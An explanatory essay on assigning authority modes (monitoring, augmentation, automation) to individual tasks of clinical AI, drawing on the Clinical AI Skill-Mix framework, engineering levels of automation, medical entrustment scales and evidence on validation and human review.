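# Automation and Augmentation in Clinical AI: Assigning Authority by Competency

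## Authority modes and the origins of assigning them by task

Clinical AI is software that takes on part of the work of caring for patients, such as reading a scan or warning that someone on a ward is getting worse. One product often does several tasks, and it can have the authority to do some alone but only advise on others. For example, a patient with paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that comes and goes, may wear a patch that records the heartbeat around the clock. The patch's software records the signal unaided. When it detects an abnormal rhythm, it also suggests how urgent the problem is, but a clinician weighs that suggestion along with everything else and makes the decision.

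Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, a theoretical paper whose authors work mainly at hospitals in Bern and New York. Their central claim is that authority is "a property of the individual competency claim, not of the system as a whole". If they are right, a hospital has to ask whether a product is autonomous separately for each task it does. They acknowledge that their framework still needs testing on actual clinical systems.

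### Competencies and modes

Safavi-Naini and colleagues define competency as what an agent can do in a specific domain, given adequate conditions. They place it between intelligence, which is the raw capacity to learn and reason, and performance, which is what an agent delivers under real constraints. Software may be competent to spot an irregular heart rhythm and still perform badly when the patch recording it has half peeled off.

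A competency claim is a statement that a system can do a specific clinical task, for specified patients, users and settings, in a declared mode. Mode is one of eight dimensions in the full scheme. The three modes differ in how much of the task's thinking the AI takes over.

In monitoring, the AI observes human reasoning and gives feedback for quality control or learning, without directly influencing the current decision. For example, a program might review a doctor's past ECG readings and report those that look wrong. In augmentation, the human reasons and decides, using the AI's output as one input among others. In automation, the AI replaces human processing for the task, and any human check comes afterwards.

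The term "monitoring" is misleading, because a heart monitor is mostly not in monitoring mode. The patch records its signal under automation, since no human does any of that work. Even the paper that defines the terms uses this one loosely. It lists monitoring among the modes of the patch system, though none of the steps it describes for that system has that mode, and elsewhere it describes software that only fetches laboratory values as "in monitoring mode". The paper's definition is a better guide than these uses.

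Augmentation and automation differ in when the human thinks. A doctor who works through a case with the AI's suggestion at hand is using augmentation, while one who signs a finished report without having worked through the case is using automation, even though both arrangements have a human "in the loop".

### What the declaration is for

Safavi-Naini and colleagues want designers to declare the mode of every competency claim. The declaration establishes accountability, so that a regulator can tell who was responsible for a decision that went wrong. It also sets the user's cognitive posture, meaning whether the user reasons actively alongside the AI or supervises its results. Finally, it obliges designers to present the output in a way that fits the declared mode.

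The third job exists because a label can be wrong in practice. Declared authority is the mode stated in the labelling, the approval or the hospital's policy. Effective authority is the influence the AI's output actually has on decisions. Suppose the patch software shows its urgency rating as a red banner with a single button marked "accept", and a tired clinician presses the button forty times a shift. The declared mode is still augmentation, but the clinician has stopped doing the reasoning that augmentation depends on.

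One reason this happens is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of this tendency. The Act's wording is a little broader than the usual definition, since it covers relying "automatically" on an output whether or not the output is wrong.

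Regulators judge a device on its intended use, not yet on its authority mode. Intended use means the purpose, users and patients for which the manufacturer markets the device. In the United States, *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, ties the term to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. An "advisory only" label therefore does not necessarily settle the intended use of a product built for one-click acceptance.

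An alternative to assigning authority by task is to grade the whole system. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, uses three levels adapted from self-driving cars and surgical robots. A level 1 agent answers queries and drafts reports, and a clinician confirms everything. A level 2 agent breaks up tasks and calls on other software by itself, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A level 3 agent runs an entire workflow with minimal oversight, from checking the quality of an image to scheduling the follow-up.

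A single number per product is easy to print and compare, and it may be enough for an agent that runs one workflow from end to end. It fits the heart patch badly, because the patch records with no more supervision than level 3 allows, but its urgency ratings belong at level 1 or 2. A hospital that bought it as "a level 2 system" would not learn from the label which outputs its staff need to think about.

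### An older model from engineering

Engineers faced the same difficulty in aircraft and control rooms well before clinical AI. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a basis for deciding which system functions to automate and how far. This mattered to them because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

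"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of one. For selecting a decision, the paper uses a ten-step scale. At step 1 the computer gives no help. At step 4 it suggests one option, at step 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At step 7 it acts and then reports to the person. At step 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

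A rough profile of the heart patch, following the account that Safavi-Naini and colleagues give of it, looks like this:

| Function | What the system does | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Records the heart's signal continuously | High |
| Analysing information | Reduces the trace to clinical features and detects an abnormal rhythm | High |
| Selecting a decision | Proposes an urgency category, which the clinician weighs | Low to middle, about step 4 |
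| Acting | Sends routine alerts to the clinician by itself, but calls an ambulance only after the clinician confirms | High for alerts, about step 5 for the ambulance |

The last row has no single value. Sending an alert and sending an ambulance are both actions, but the consequences of a mistake differ greatly, so one level for "acting" in general would be wrong for one of them. The clinical proposal by Safavi-Naini and colleagues also divides reasoning into stages. It has seven, and it calls the stage at which the AI enters the anchoring layer. It goes further than the engineering model by attaching authority to a claim about a particular task at that stage, for particular patients in a particular setting.

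The older scale also distinguishes more finely between augmentation and automation. Augmentation corresponds roughly to the steps up to 5, and automation to those from 7 upwards. Step 6 fits neither, because the person can intervene before the machine acts, which resembles augmentation, but the machine proceeds if the person does nothing, which is closer to automation. Someone would have to decide which mode applied to a clinical product with a countdown and a cancel button. The scale has no step for monitoring, because in that mode the machine checks the person.

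### Entrustment in medical training

The other source is medical education. Safavi-Naini and colleagues list entrustable professional activities among the theoretical foundations of their scheme. Olle ten Cate, an education researcher in Utrecht, proposed these activities in 2005 as a way to decide when a trainee may do a task alone.

ten Cate and Taylor (2020), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, define such an activity as a unit of professional practice that supervisors can fully entrust to a trainee who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Managing patients with cataract is one. The unit can be tiny: if a student nurse takes a temperature and enters it in the record, and nobody double-checks, that already qualifies in principle. The mark of a real activity is that the result "does not have to be checked again". The point of dividing work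 up this way is that a medical licence covers far too much for any one educator to judge, while long lists of abstract abilities are too remote from what doctors do all day.

For each activity, a supervisor places the trainee at one of five levels:

1. The trainee may be present and observe, but not do the activity.
2. The trainee may do it with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee may do it with no supervisor in the room, but with one quickly available.
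4. The trainee may do it unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior trainees in it.

ten Cate and Taylor illustrate this with the portfolio of a trainee called Jones, who has four activities to master over four years of specialty training. Early in the third year Jones is at level 3 on the first, level 2 on the second, level 5 on the third and level 4 on the fourth. So Jones teaches juniors one part of the job while still needing a supervisor in the room for another. Nobody in the hospital finds this odd, and nobody would try to sum Jones up as "a level 3 doctor".

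Ten Cate and Taylor use "competency" to mean a quality of a person and "activity" to mean a piece of work, and they complain that educators keep confusing the two. In their terms, what the clinical AI framework calls a competency is mostly an activity, together with a claim that some software can do it.

### How far software resembles a trainee

Several groups have applied entrustment to AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues (2025) propose that educators entrust AI tools with one task at a time, using a scale made for AI. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the software should start by detecting discrepancies and leaving intervention to others, and should gain autonomy only as evidence of its safety accumulates.

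Trainees and software are alike on the points that matter most for the central claim, since both are trusted with a particular task in a particular setting. ten Cate and Taylor describe an obstetrics trainee who manages complex deliveries unsupervised at a general hospital, but who may need to drop back to level 2 or 3 for a while after moving to a referral centre where all the patients are highly complex. Moving software from one hospital's patients to another's raises the same concern.

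Both cases also need evidence before anyone reduces supervision, and custom is a poor guide to how much. Gastroenterology trainees had to complete 140 supervised colonoscopies before working independently, but a study that ten Cate and Taylor cite found that it took 500 for all trainees to reach a 90% success rate. Software is easier to test because a developer can run it on thousands of stored heart traces without troubling a patient. However, stored traces do not show how clinicians will respond to the output, and augmentation requires testing that response as well as the software.

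The analogy between AI systems and trainees stops holding after trust is given. In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system, unlike a trainee, does not learn from a supervisor's correction. It may also get worse without warning when its maker updates the model, so someone has to keep verifying it. They write about teaching, but their objections also apply to patient care.

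A trainee's entrustment can lapse through disuse, and ten Cate and Taylor recommend stating for each activity how long that takes. Software does not lose skill through disuse, and its entrustment ought to lapse instead when the version changes, even if that is a week after the last test. The lapse affects every hospital running that version at once.

Supervisors also consider character. ten Cate and Taylor list five features that make a trainee trustworthy: agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility. Attitudes like these tend to show across many activities, so a resident who has been honest and careful on the ward gives a supervisor some reason to trust them in the clinic. Gin and colleagues try to keep part of this approach for AI, and would judge a tool on its ability, integrity and benevolence. For a program that classifies heart rhythms, integrity and benevolence seem to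 describe only the conduct of the company behind it. Because the program has no character to generalise from, its success on one task is weaker evidence about the next than a person's would be. The case for assigning authority by task is therefore, if anything, stronger for software than for trainees, for whom the approach was designed.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues include in their model of an AI agent an action called Request Confirmation, in which the system hands the case to a human when its confidence falls below a threshold or the next step lies outside its permitted scope. This is a useful but partial substitute for humility because it depends on the confidence score, and a system that is confident but wrong will not hand over a case if the next step is within its scope.

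Finally, a trainee is working towards a licence and remains morally accountable for what happens to the patient. Software has no licence for a medical board to revoke, and Patil and colleagues write that it "carries no accountability". A responsible person is still at the bedside when a supervisor steps back from a level 4 trainee, but there may be nobody there when a hospital automates a task. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand who will be accountable for the result.

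## How a competency claim is specified

Before a hospital can decide who answers for a task, someone has to say exactly what the task is. "Helps with heart failure" could mean finding an old scan or ordering a drug. Safavi-Naini and colleagues' format for competency claims, the Clinical AI Skill-Mix, has eight dimensions. Five describe the clinical situation, and three describe how the AI takes part in the reasoning. One choice on each dimension gives a "cell", and a single product can cover several cells.

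### The eight dimensions

The last column of this table holds the sample claim that Safavi-Naini and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Dimension | What it states | Options | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The disease, injury, risk or complaint | 1,918 | Heart failure |
| Care phase | How far the illness and its care have progressed | 7 | Treatment planning |
| Care setting | Where the care takes place | 12 | Emergency room |
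| Care task | The clinical activity | 58 | Counselling |
| Provider role | The health worker whose reasoning the AI supports | 86 | Cardiologist |
| Agent facing | Whose reasoning the AI engages | 4 | Provider |
| Anchoring layer | The stage of reasoning at which the AI enters | 7 | Input |
| Assigned authority | How much of the thinking the AI takes over | 3 | Augmentation |

Many of the options come from existing catalogues. Conditions are identified by the three-character codes of ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, in which I21 is an acute heart attack. A claim can also specify a complaint, such as breathlessness, because patients often arrive without a diagnosis. The roles come from the World Health Organization's classification of health workers.

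The seven care phases begin with identifying people at risk and detecting disease that has no symptoms yet. Diagnosis and treatment planning come next, then care after treatment, follow-up and help with coping. A patient can be in more than one phase at once, for example when doctors are treating a disease while investigating a complication of it. The AI can face the provider, the patient, the encounter between the two (as a tool that helps them reach a decision together), or the "ecosystem", which covers records, other software and services such as ambulance dispatch.

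Care task looks like the weakest dimension. Its 58 options come from the Physician Competency Reference Set, a list of what educators expect of doctors, whose domains include professionalism and personal development. Those are qualities of a person, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a program to perform one of them in an emergency room. Ten Cate and Taylor complain about the same confusion of personal qualities with tasks in medical education. The MedHELM benchmark, which Safavi-Naini and colleagues mention as an alternative, sorts 121 medical tasks into five categories and seems a better list for software.

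The format also has no place for the patient's age or language, the make of the scanner, the hospital or the software version, though any of these can matter a great deal. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same medical exam questions in different languages. One model's accuracy fell from 93% in English to 54% in Yoruba, yet both results would belong to the same cell.

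### The anchoring layers

The seven anchoring layers follow a model of how clinicians reach decisions. The model takes from psychology the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System I) and slow, deliberate thinking (System II). Suppose a woman arrives at the emergency room short of breath. Software could enter her doctor's reasoning at any of these points:

| Layer | What happens there | What software might do |
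|---|---|---|
| Input | Gathering and presenting data | Fetch her last heart scan and kidney results |
| Data processor | Turning data into relevant cues | Point out that she has gained four kilos in a week |
| Hypothesis | Generating possible explanations | List heart failure, pneumonia and a clot in the lung |
| System I | Recognising a pattern quickly | Mark her chest X-ray as typical of fluid on the lungs |
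| System II | Analysing deliberately | Check each explanation against her blood tests |
| Reflection | Checking the reasoning and its confidence | Warn that nobody has ruled out the clot |
| Action | Carrying out the decision | Enter the order for a diuretic |

The number of later steps an error affects depends on the layer where it occurs. If the software retrieves another patient's kidney results, every later step relies on them, and the doctor can reason correctly and still choose the wrong dose. An error at the hypothesis layer or in System I or II directly affects the conclusion, so Safavi-Naini and colleagues want higher accuracy and more transparency there. An error at the action layer does not affect the reasoning, but the patient can still get the wrong drug.

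Software at the System I layer adds to a doctor's mental work, even when its predictions are instant. The doctor has to read the output and weigh it consciously, whereas intuition operates below awareness.

Products may not fit neatly into these layers. A program that prints "fluid on the lungs, 92%" has recognised a pattern, proposed an explanation and stated a confidence, so two people could reasonably place it in different cells. Safavi-Naini and colleagues do not report testing whether users of the format would agree, and the framework has not yet been validated prospectively.

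### Changing only the authority

Written as a sentence, the sample claim is roughly that when a cardiologist in an emergency room counsels a patient with heart failure about treatment, the software gathers and presents the relevant information, and the cardiologist treats it as one source among others.

Now change "augmentation" to "automation" and leave the other seven dimensions alone. The code can stay the same, but the cardiologist now relies on the software's summary without searching the record, and any check of the summary comes later. Several other things have to change as a result:

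- **The evidence.** Under augmentation, the developer has to show that cardiologists counsel at least as well with the software as without it. Under automation, the critical figure is how often the summary leaves out something important, because nobody is reading the record at the time and could notice a missing allergy.
- **The screen.** Augmentation needs the record within easy reach of the summary. Automation needs a log that someone can audit, and a rule for when the software should stop and hand the job back.
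- **The staffing.** Someone needs the time and the duty to check summaries afterwards.

If the software switched to monitoring, the cardiologist would gather the information alone, and the software would later report what the cardiologist had missed. The software would have to stay off the screen during the consultation, and the test of its worth would be whether the cardiologist missed less the following month.

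*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots and AI in clinical care, also matches the measurements to the degree of autonomy. When a human approves each recommendation, the review proposes measuring diagnostic agreement, false alarms and workload. When the system carries out a bounded task under supervision, the review proposes counting successes, human interventions and safety stops.

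*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil framework that rates what an AI system can do separately from what the company allows it to do. The capability rating sets a ceiling, and the company then uses a risk assessment to choose a permitted level at or below it. The company can later raise or lower the permitted level without reassessing the capability.

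Separating capability from authority is useful because it stops people from treating a capable system as an authorised one. The separation probably does not carry over completely to clinical work, though, because a test of augmentation covers the cardiologist and the software together. A good result for the pair does not show that the software can work alone, so giving the software more authority requires new evidence. Reducing its authority also requires new evidence if the earlier tests covered only the software.

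### Counting the cells

The number of possible claims is the product of the options on each dimension. The clinical situation gives

1,918 × 7 × 12 × 58 × 86 = 803,626,656 combinations,

and the AI's part in the reasoning gives

4 × 7 × 3 = 84 patterns.

Multiplied together, these make 67,504,639,104 cells, or about 67.5 billion.

Many of the cells describe nothing that ever happens, such as a dentist planning the treatment of a heart attack in a rehabilitation centre. A quarter are ecosystem-facing cells, for which Safavi-Naini and colleagues have not yet worked out the layers, because a database has no reasoning for the AI to enter. Excluding those leaves about 50.6 billion. The authors say that the total stays vast after irrelevant combinations are removed, though they do not estimate it. They are probably right, since keeping even a thousandth of the full total would leave more than 67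 million cells.

However, the count depends heavily on the catalogue. *Clinical Skill-Mix Dimensions*, an undated page on the project's website, lists 98 conditions, 12 disease states, 24 combinations of location and resources, 20 skills and 5 roles. That makes about 2.8 million clinical combinations instead of 804 million. Replacing the 58 care tasks with MedHELM's 121 would roughly double the larger figure. The count measures how finely a catalogue divides medicine, so it cannot show how complicated medicine is or how many separate ways software can fail.

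### Does evidence carry over between cells?

Safavi-Naini and colleagues conclude from the size of this space that validation in one cell provides "minimal evidence" for performance in another. If so, a successful trial of the sample claim with cardiologists would give a hospital almost no evidence of how the same software performs when emergency physicians use it.

This does not follow from the framework's structure, although they present it as an implication. Billions of cells could still succeed and fail together, and whether they do is an empirical question.

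Their evidence comes from external validation, which means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where its developers built it. They state that fewer than 6% of radiology models keep their original performance, citing *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022). But according to that review's abstract, 70 of 86 algorithms (81%) lost at least some performance on external data, which leaves 19% that reported no loss. About a quarter lost 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average drop of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

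Individual cases vary just as widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a model whose specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients, and a prostate MRI classifier that fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a model based on movement or handwriting whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training. It also lists a brain-scan model that did slightly better at a new hospital than on its original data.

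These tests support the claim about cells less than they first appear to, because they mostly change the hospital, the equipment or the patients and keep the condition and the task the same. In Skill-Mix terms, they often compare results within a single cell. They show that one successful test is not enough to establish competency in even one cell, and dividing the eight dimensions more finely would not fix that.

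Yang and colleagues tested four general models on 86 clinical tasks without training the models on any of them. These models pick from fixed answers in under half a second, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model for each task scored 1.00 at identifying findings stated in chest X-ray reports, but 0.54 at detecting a clot in the lung on CT. The best score for detecting bleeding on a head scan, a fairly similar task, was 0.90, so a hospital that used that score to predict performance on lung clots would have seriously overestimated it.

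But the same study also contains some of the best evidence that cells share underlying skills, at least for reading text. On 13 of 26 text tasks, the best general model matched or beat the best published result, and some of those results came from models trained specifically for the task. It did so on only 8 of 35 image tasks.

Shared skill between tasks is useful as evidence only if a score on one helps predict a score on the other. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study from outside medicine, measured this across 45 models. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.66. Controlling for each model's general ability reduced the average to 0.09, although it was 0.38 for tasks in the same family. So a good score on one task is evidence about another mainly because it reflects the model's general ability.

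Correlations of this kind show which model is likely to be better, but the best available model may still be too poor to use in medicine.

Requiring separate evidence for every cell is also impractical. Testing all 67.5 billion cells at one a minute would take about 128,000 years. Existing tests cover a small and lopsided part of the space. *InclusionMed* (2026) classified 1,034 tasks from five medical benchmarks and could identify a country for about a third of them. Of those, 94% were from the United States. If evidence from one cell never applied to another, hospitals could justify using clinical AI in very few cells. They also could not justify employing cardiologists, since no examiner tests a cardiologist on each of the 9.3 million clinical combinations that the Skill-Mix assigns to a single role.

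"Minimal evidence" is therefore too strong as a general rule. Elsewhere in the paper, Safavi-Naini and colleagues make a more moderate claim that is easier to defend: evidence from one setting "may require extension" before anyone applies it to another. Evidence carries over well between some cells and badly between others, and it is hard to predict which. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger loss of performance and found none.

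### Grouping and sampling

If there are too many cells to test each one, evaluators can group cells that behave alike, test some from each group, and extrapolate only within that group, but the right groups are hard to find.

Before summarising their results, Yang and colleagues sorted their tasks into six tiers by where the answer is found, such as in general medical knowledge, a written report or an image. The average score ran from 0.94 for medical knowledge down to 0.69 for findings on three-dimensional scans, so the tiers separated easier work from harder. The tiers do not correspond to the dimensions of the Skill-Mix, none of which distinguishes text from images. Scores for tasks within the three-dimensional tier ranged from 0.48 to 0.90, so the tier's average would be a poor reason to trust or reject any one of them.

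Grouping tasks by name is also risky, because a group labelled "cardiology" might mix largely unrelated skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying skills behind many test scores. It found that some tasks that seemed closely related depended on different skills. The study was not about medicine, but its advice to check groupings against actual scores seems sound there too.

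Once a group of cells exists, a tester can assess it with a small random sample. Suppose a tester draws 59 cells at random from a large group and the software passes in every one. If the software would fail in 5% or more of the group, the chance of 59 straight passes would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. The tester can then be 95% confident that the software would fail in fewer than 5% of the cells, whether the group contains ten thousand cells or a billion.

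Current practice falls short of this. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that recent studies of general-purpose ECG models used up to 10 or 11 external datasets to cover several tasks and institutions. Using that many is far better than using one, but researchers generally have to use the datasets that exist, which are not a random sample.

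Even if a group of a million cells is properly sampled, a failure rate just under 5% means the software does not work in almost 50,000 of them, and the sample does not show which ones. That uncertainty might be tolerable where a clinician still reasons through each case, but the sample is a weak basis for automating any particular task, which ought to have its own test.

### Levels instead of cells

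Eight dimensions are a lot to fill in, and many schemes use a single scale instead. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* gives a whole medical agent one of three levels. Zheng and colleagues give each application one permitted level out of five, from "hands on" to "mind off". They argue for a small number of levels because lawyers and risk managers take part in these reviews, and because people apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. That is a fair criticism of a format with billions of cells, but a single level on either scale does not show which outputs need close attention.

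A scale can rate each function of a product separately. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) does this with levels from 0 to 5 that resemble the ones for self-driving cars. The software that finds a landmark on an X-ray can be at one level while the robot that guides the drill is at another. The important step is from level 2, where a system only advises, to level 3, where it carries out tasks that the dentist has delegated. Like the Skill-Mix, the framework has not been empirically validated.

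Shujaat also attaches a "clinical operating domain" to each level, which is the boundary within which the system has been validated. It includes the patient category, the imaging type, the contraindications and the time during which a step can still be reversed. The Skill-Mix leaves most of this out, so it would put a cut that nobody can undo in the same "action" layer as an order that a nurse can cancel.

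The dental scale is less informative about thinking. In the automated version of the heart-failure claim, for example, the cardiologist relies on the software's summary. The software takes no clinical action, so it does not reach level 3. Its function resembles that of the documentation tools at level 1, but level 1 assumes continuous supervision, which the automated version lacks. The Skill-Mix captures the shift to automation because it defines authority by who does the reasoning.

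To avoid the weakness of a single label, Wu and colleagues report autonomy on four linked dimensions: the robot's own abilities, such as sensing and movement; the kind of advice the AI can give; how far the workflow can run before a person has to step in; and which people set the goals, approve risky actions and answer for the result. For example, one robot scans the thyroid by itself. Its developers describe the scanning as fully autonomous, but clinicians still interpret the findings, and a report on all four dimensions would include both facts.

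Wu and colleagues still sort systems into four overall levels, which loses some of the detail again. Their "task-based autonomy" level includes both the thyroid scanner and a robotic system that repaired abdominal aortic aneurysms in four patients, where a mistake could be fatal. They therefore want developers to validate each task against measures suited to its clinical context, regardless of the system's level.

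## Why tasks within one system can warrant different modes

Once a hospital has specified the tasks a product does, it has to choose a mode for each. Tasks differ in how often the software gets them wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and whether anyone can undo it. They also differ in how easily a human can check the output, how long the decision can wait, and how much the right answer depends on the patient's values or on human contact.

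The heart patch shows most of these differences. A false alarm takes up a minute of a clinician's time, but a patient can die if the software rates a dangerous rhythm as routine. A cardiologist can check one flagged rhythm against the trace in seconds, but would have to read the full two weeks of recording to confirm that the software missed nothing. An ambulance must be called immediately, whereas the decision to start a blood thinner can usually wait. That decision also depends on the patient, because the drug lowers the risk of a stroke and raises the risk of a bleed.

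A task's urgency can favor automation even when its irreversibility would normally favor a human decision, so high stakes alone do not determine the mode. An implantable defibrillator, for example, shocks the heart without human approval when it detects a lethal rhythm. The shock cannot be undone, but the patient could die before a doctor approved it.

### The Skill-Mix criteria

Safavi-Naini and colleagues offer three criteria for choosing between augmentation and automation. The first is encodability, or how fully the knowledge a task needs can be written down. Guidelines and diagnostic criteria favour automation, while tacit expertise favours augmentation. The second is reversibility, because a decision that can't be undone warrants more human oversight. Third, they consider relational requirements, and would keep tasks that work partly through human connection in augmentation even if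 software could do them.

"Automation and Augmentation in Clinical AI" argues more broadly that pattern recognition (System I) suits automation if developers can collect the training data. It argues that deliberation (System II) over unfamiliar cases, competing values or patients' preferences requires augmentation, because it involves moral judgement and accountability that must stay with people.

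The claim about pattern recognition is hard to reconcile with the encodability criterion. Intuitive pattern recognition is largely tacit, and Safavi-Naini and colleagues say that tasks resting on tacit intuition may stay unsuitable for automation however well the software scores. But a neural network learns from examples that radiologists can label without explaining what they saw. Having good examples therefore seems to matter more than being able to state the rule.

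Measured performance does not follow the division between pattern recognition and deliberation either. Spotting a lung clot on a CT scan is largely pattern recognition, yet the best of the general models that Yang and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. Deciding what to do for a patient is among the most deliberative tasks in medicine. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues, tested this with 92 practising physicians and five written cases. GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who used only conventional references, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision making but don't replace it*, and physicians with GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone.

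Physicians and language models can also have different strengths within a single workflow. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, physicians were better at finding errors in reports and at BI-RADS reasoning, which grades how suspicious a breast finding is. The models scored higher on assessing treatment response and recommending follow-up. This split would be hard to predict by asking which tasks involve intuition.

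The claim about deliberation rests on a moral argument, so a high score does not refute it. However, that argument covers only some deliberation. Working out whether a patient with chest pain has a torn aorta can take careful reasoning about an unusual case, but the answer does not depend on what anyone values. Whether a frail 88-year-old should have surgery to repair the tear depends a great deal on what she wants, which is a strong reason to keep people reasoning about the surgery. For the diagnosis, the better question is which arrangement gets it right more often.

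Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, draw a similar line in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but want humans to stay accountable for treatment decisions. Rodman also worked on a study, covered in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), in which a model made better diagnoses than doctors from the written records of real emergency patients. Treatment is still a broad category, though, and choosing a standard antibiotic for a simple infection involves far less weighing of values than deciding whether to operate.

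### The automation scope of practice

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, turn criteria like these into a procedure that a hospital could follow. They call it an automation scope of practice, and it has four steps:

1. Split the workflow into separate tasks, such as summarising a record or recommending a treatment.
2. Give each task a starting tier, based on its clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, how urgent it is and how much it depends on a physician's judgement in context.
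3. Apply four triggers that can call for closer review: severe harm if the output is wrong; an irreversible or urgent next action; uncertainty, or conflict with the clinician's view; and a plausible risk that algorithmic bias distorts the result.
4. Allocate authority by stating who may act on the output, who must supervise or sign, and when someone else must review it.

Tier 0 is for work that nobody may delegate, such as a final diagnosis or a chemotherapy dose, so the software can only offer information or options. Tier 1 is for assistance such as drafting a note, which a clinician checks before signing. At tier 2 the software offers analysis, such as a list of possible diagnoses, and the clinician has to reason independently before accepting, changing or rejecting it. At tier 3 the software can carry out predefined steps, such as scheduling a follow-up, under institutional rules and with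 monitoring afterwards. The tiers are not numbered in order of strictness. Tiers 0 to 2 are forms of augmentation, tier 3 is automation, and no tier corresponds to the monitoring mode.

Pan and colleagues wrote the scheme for generative AI, but its steps fit the heart patch well enough to try. The assignments here are illustrative:

| Task | Starting tier | A trigger that might apply | What happens then |
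|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the patient about symptoms and missed doses | 3 | The patient reports fainting | A clinician takes over |
| Summarising the past week's heart rhythm | 1 | The patch came loose and data are missing | The clinician reads the trace |
| Proposing an urgency rating | 2 | The clinician disagrees with the rating | A second clinician reviews the case |
| Sending a routine alert | 3 | The rhythm falls outside the protocol | A clinician reviews the recording at once |
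| Calling an ambulance | 0 | An urgent action with severe consequences | A clinician decides |
| Starting a blood thinner | 0 | A serious risk of bleeding | The physician advises and the patient decides |

One product's tasks fall into all four tiers, which supports assigning authority by task. Classifying them also exposes some weaknesses in the scheme.

Sending an ambulance is in tier 0, where Pan and colleagues permit no autonomous action, because the call is urgent and the stakes are high. But the clinician might not answer for ten minutes, and a patient who needs an ambulance may die without one, while an unnecessary ambulance costs money and frightens the patient. Under their scheme, urgency is a reason for more human control, but it can also be a reason for less, as with the defibrillator. Sending the ambulance unless a clinician cancels it within a minute would probably be safer.

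Summaries look misplaced in tier 1, which is for output that a clinician can readily verify. One of Pan and colleagues' own examples is a fluent summary that leaves out a recent change in medication. To find an omission, the clinician has to read the record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Risk and urgency also appear in both the second and third steps. The overlap makes more sense if the tier describes the task in general and most of the triggers describe the individual patient. Pan and colleagues want a task to move to a stricter tier when, for example, the patient is unstable or the data are incomplete. Bias is different because a physician can hardly detect it in a single case, so Pan and colleagues want the institution to set that trigger mainly in advance, using local results for different patient groups.

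They acknowledge that they have no prospective evidence that the scheme works, and that too many triggers could cause delays and alert fatigue. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, propose a comparable scheme for the offices that run clinical trials. They also consider how mature the evidence for a use is and whether the site has the capacity to manage it. By that reasoning, two hospitals could sensibly use different modes for the same task in the same product.

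### When review helps

All these schemes assume that human review makes an output safer. Some simple algebra shows when it does. Suppose the software gets a proportion *p* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a wrong output with probability *c* and spoils a correct one with probability *f*. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

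error after review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than *p* only if pc > (1 − p)f, so review reduces the number of errors only when *p* is greater than f / (c + f).

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer corrects half of the software's errors (c = 0.5) and spoils 2% of its correct outputs (f = 0.02). If the software is wrong 5% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 4.4%. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, review raises the error rate to about 2.5%. Review breaks even when the software is wrong about 3.8% of the time. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but at 1% there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. So if one product does two tasks with different error rates, review by the same doctor could reduce errors in one task and increase them in the other.

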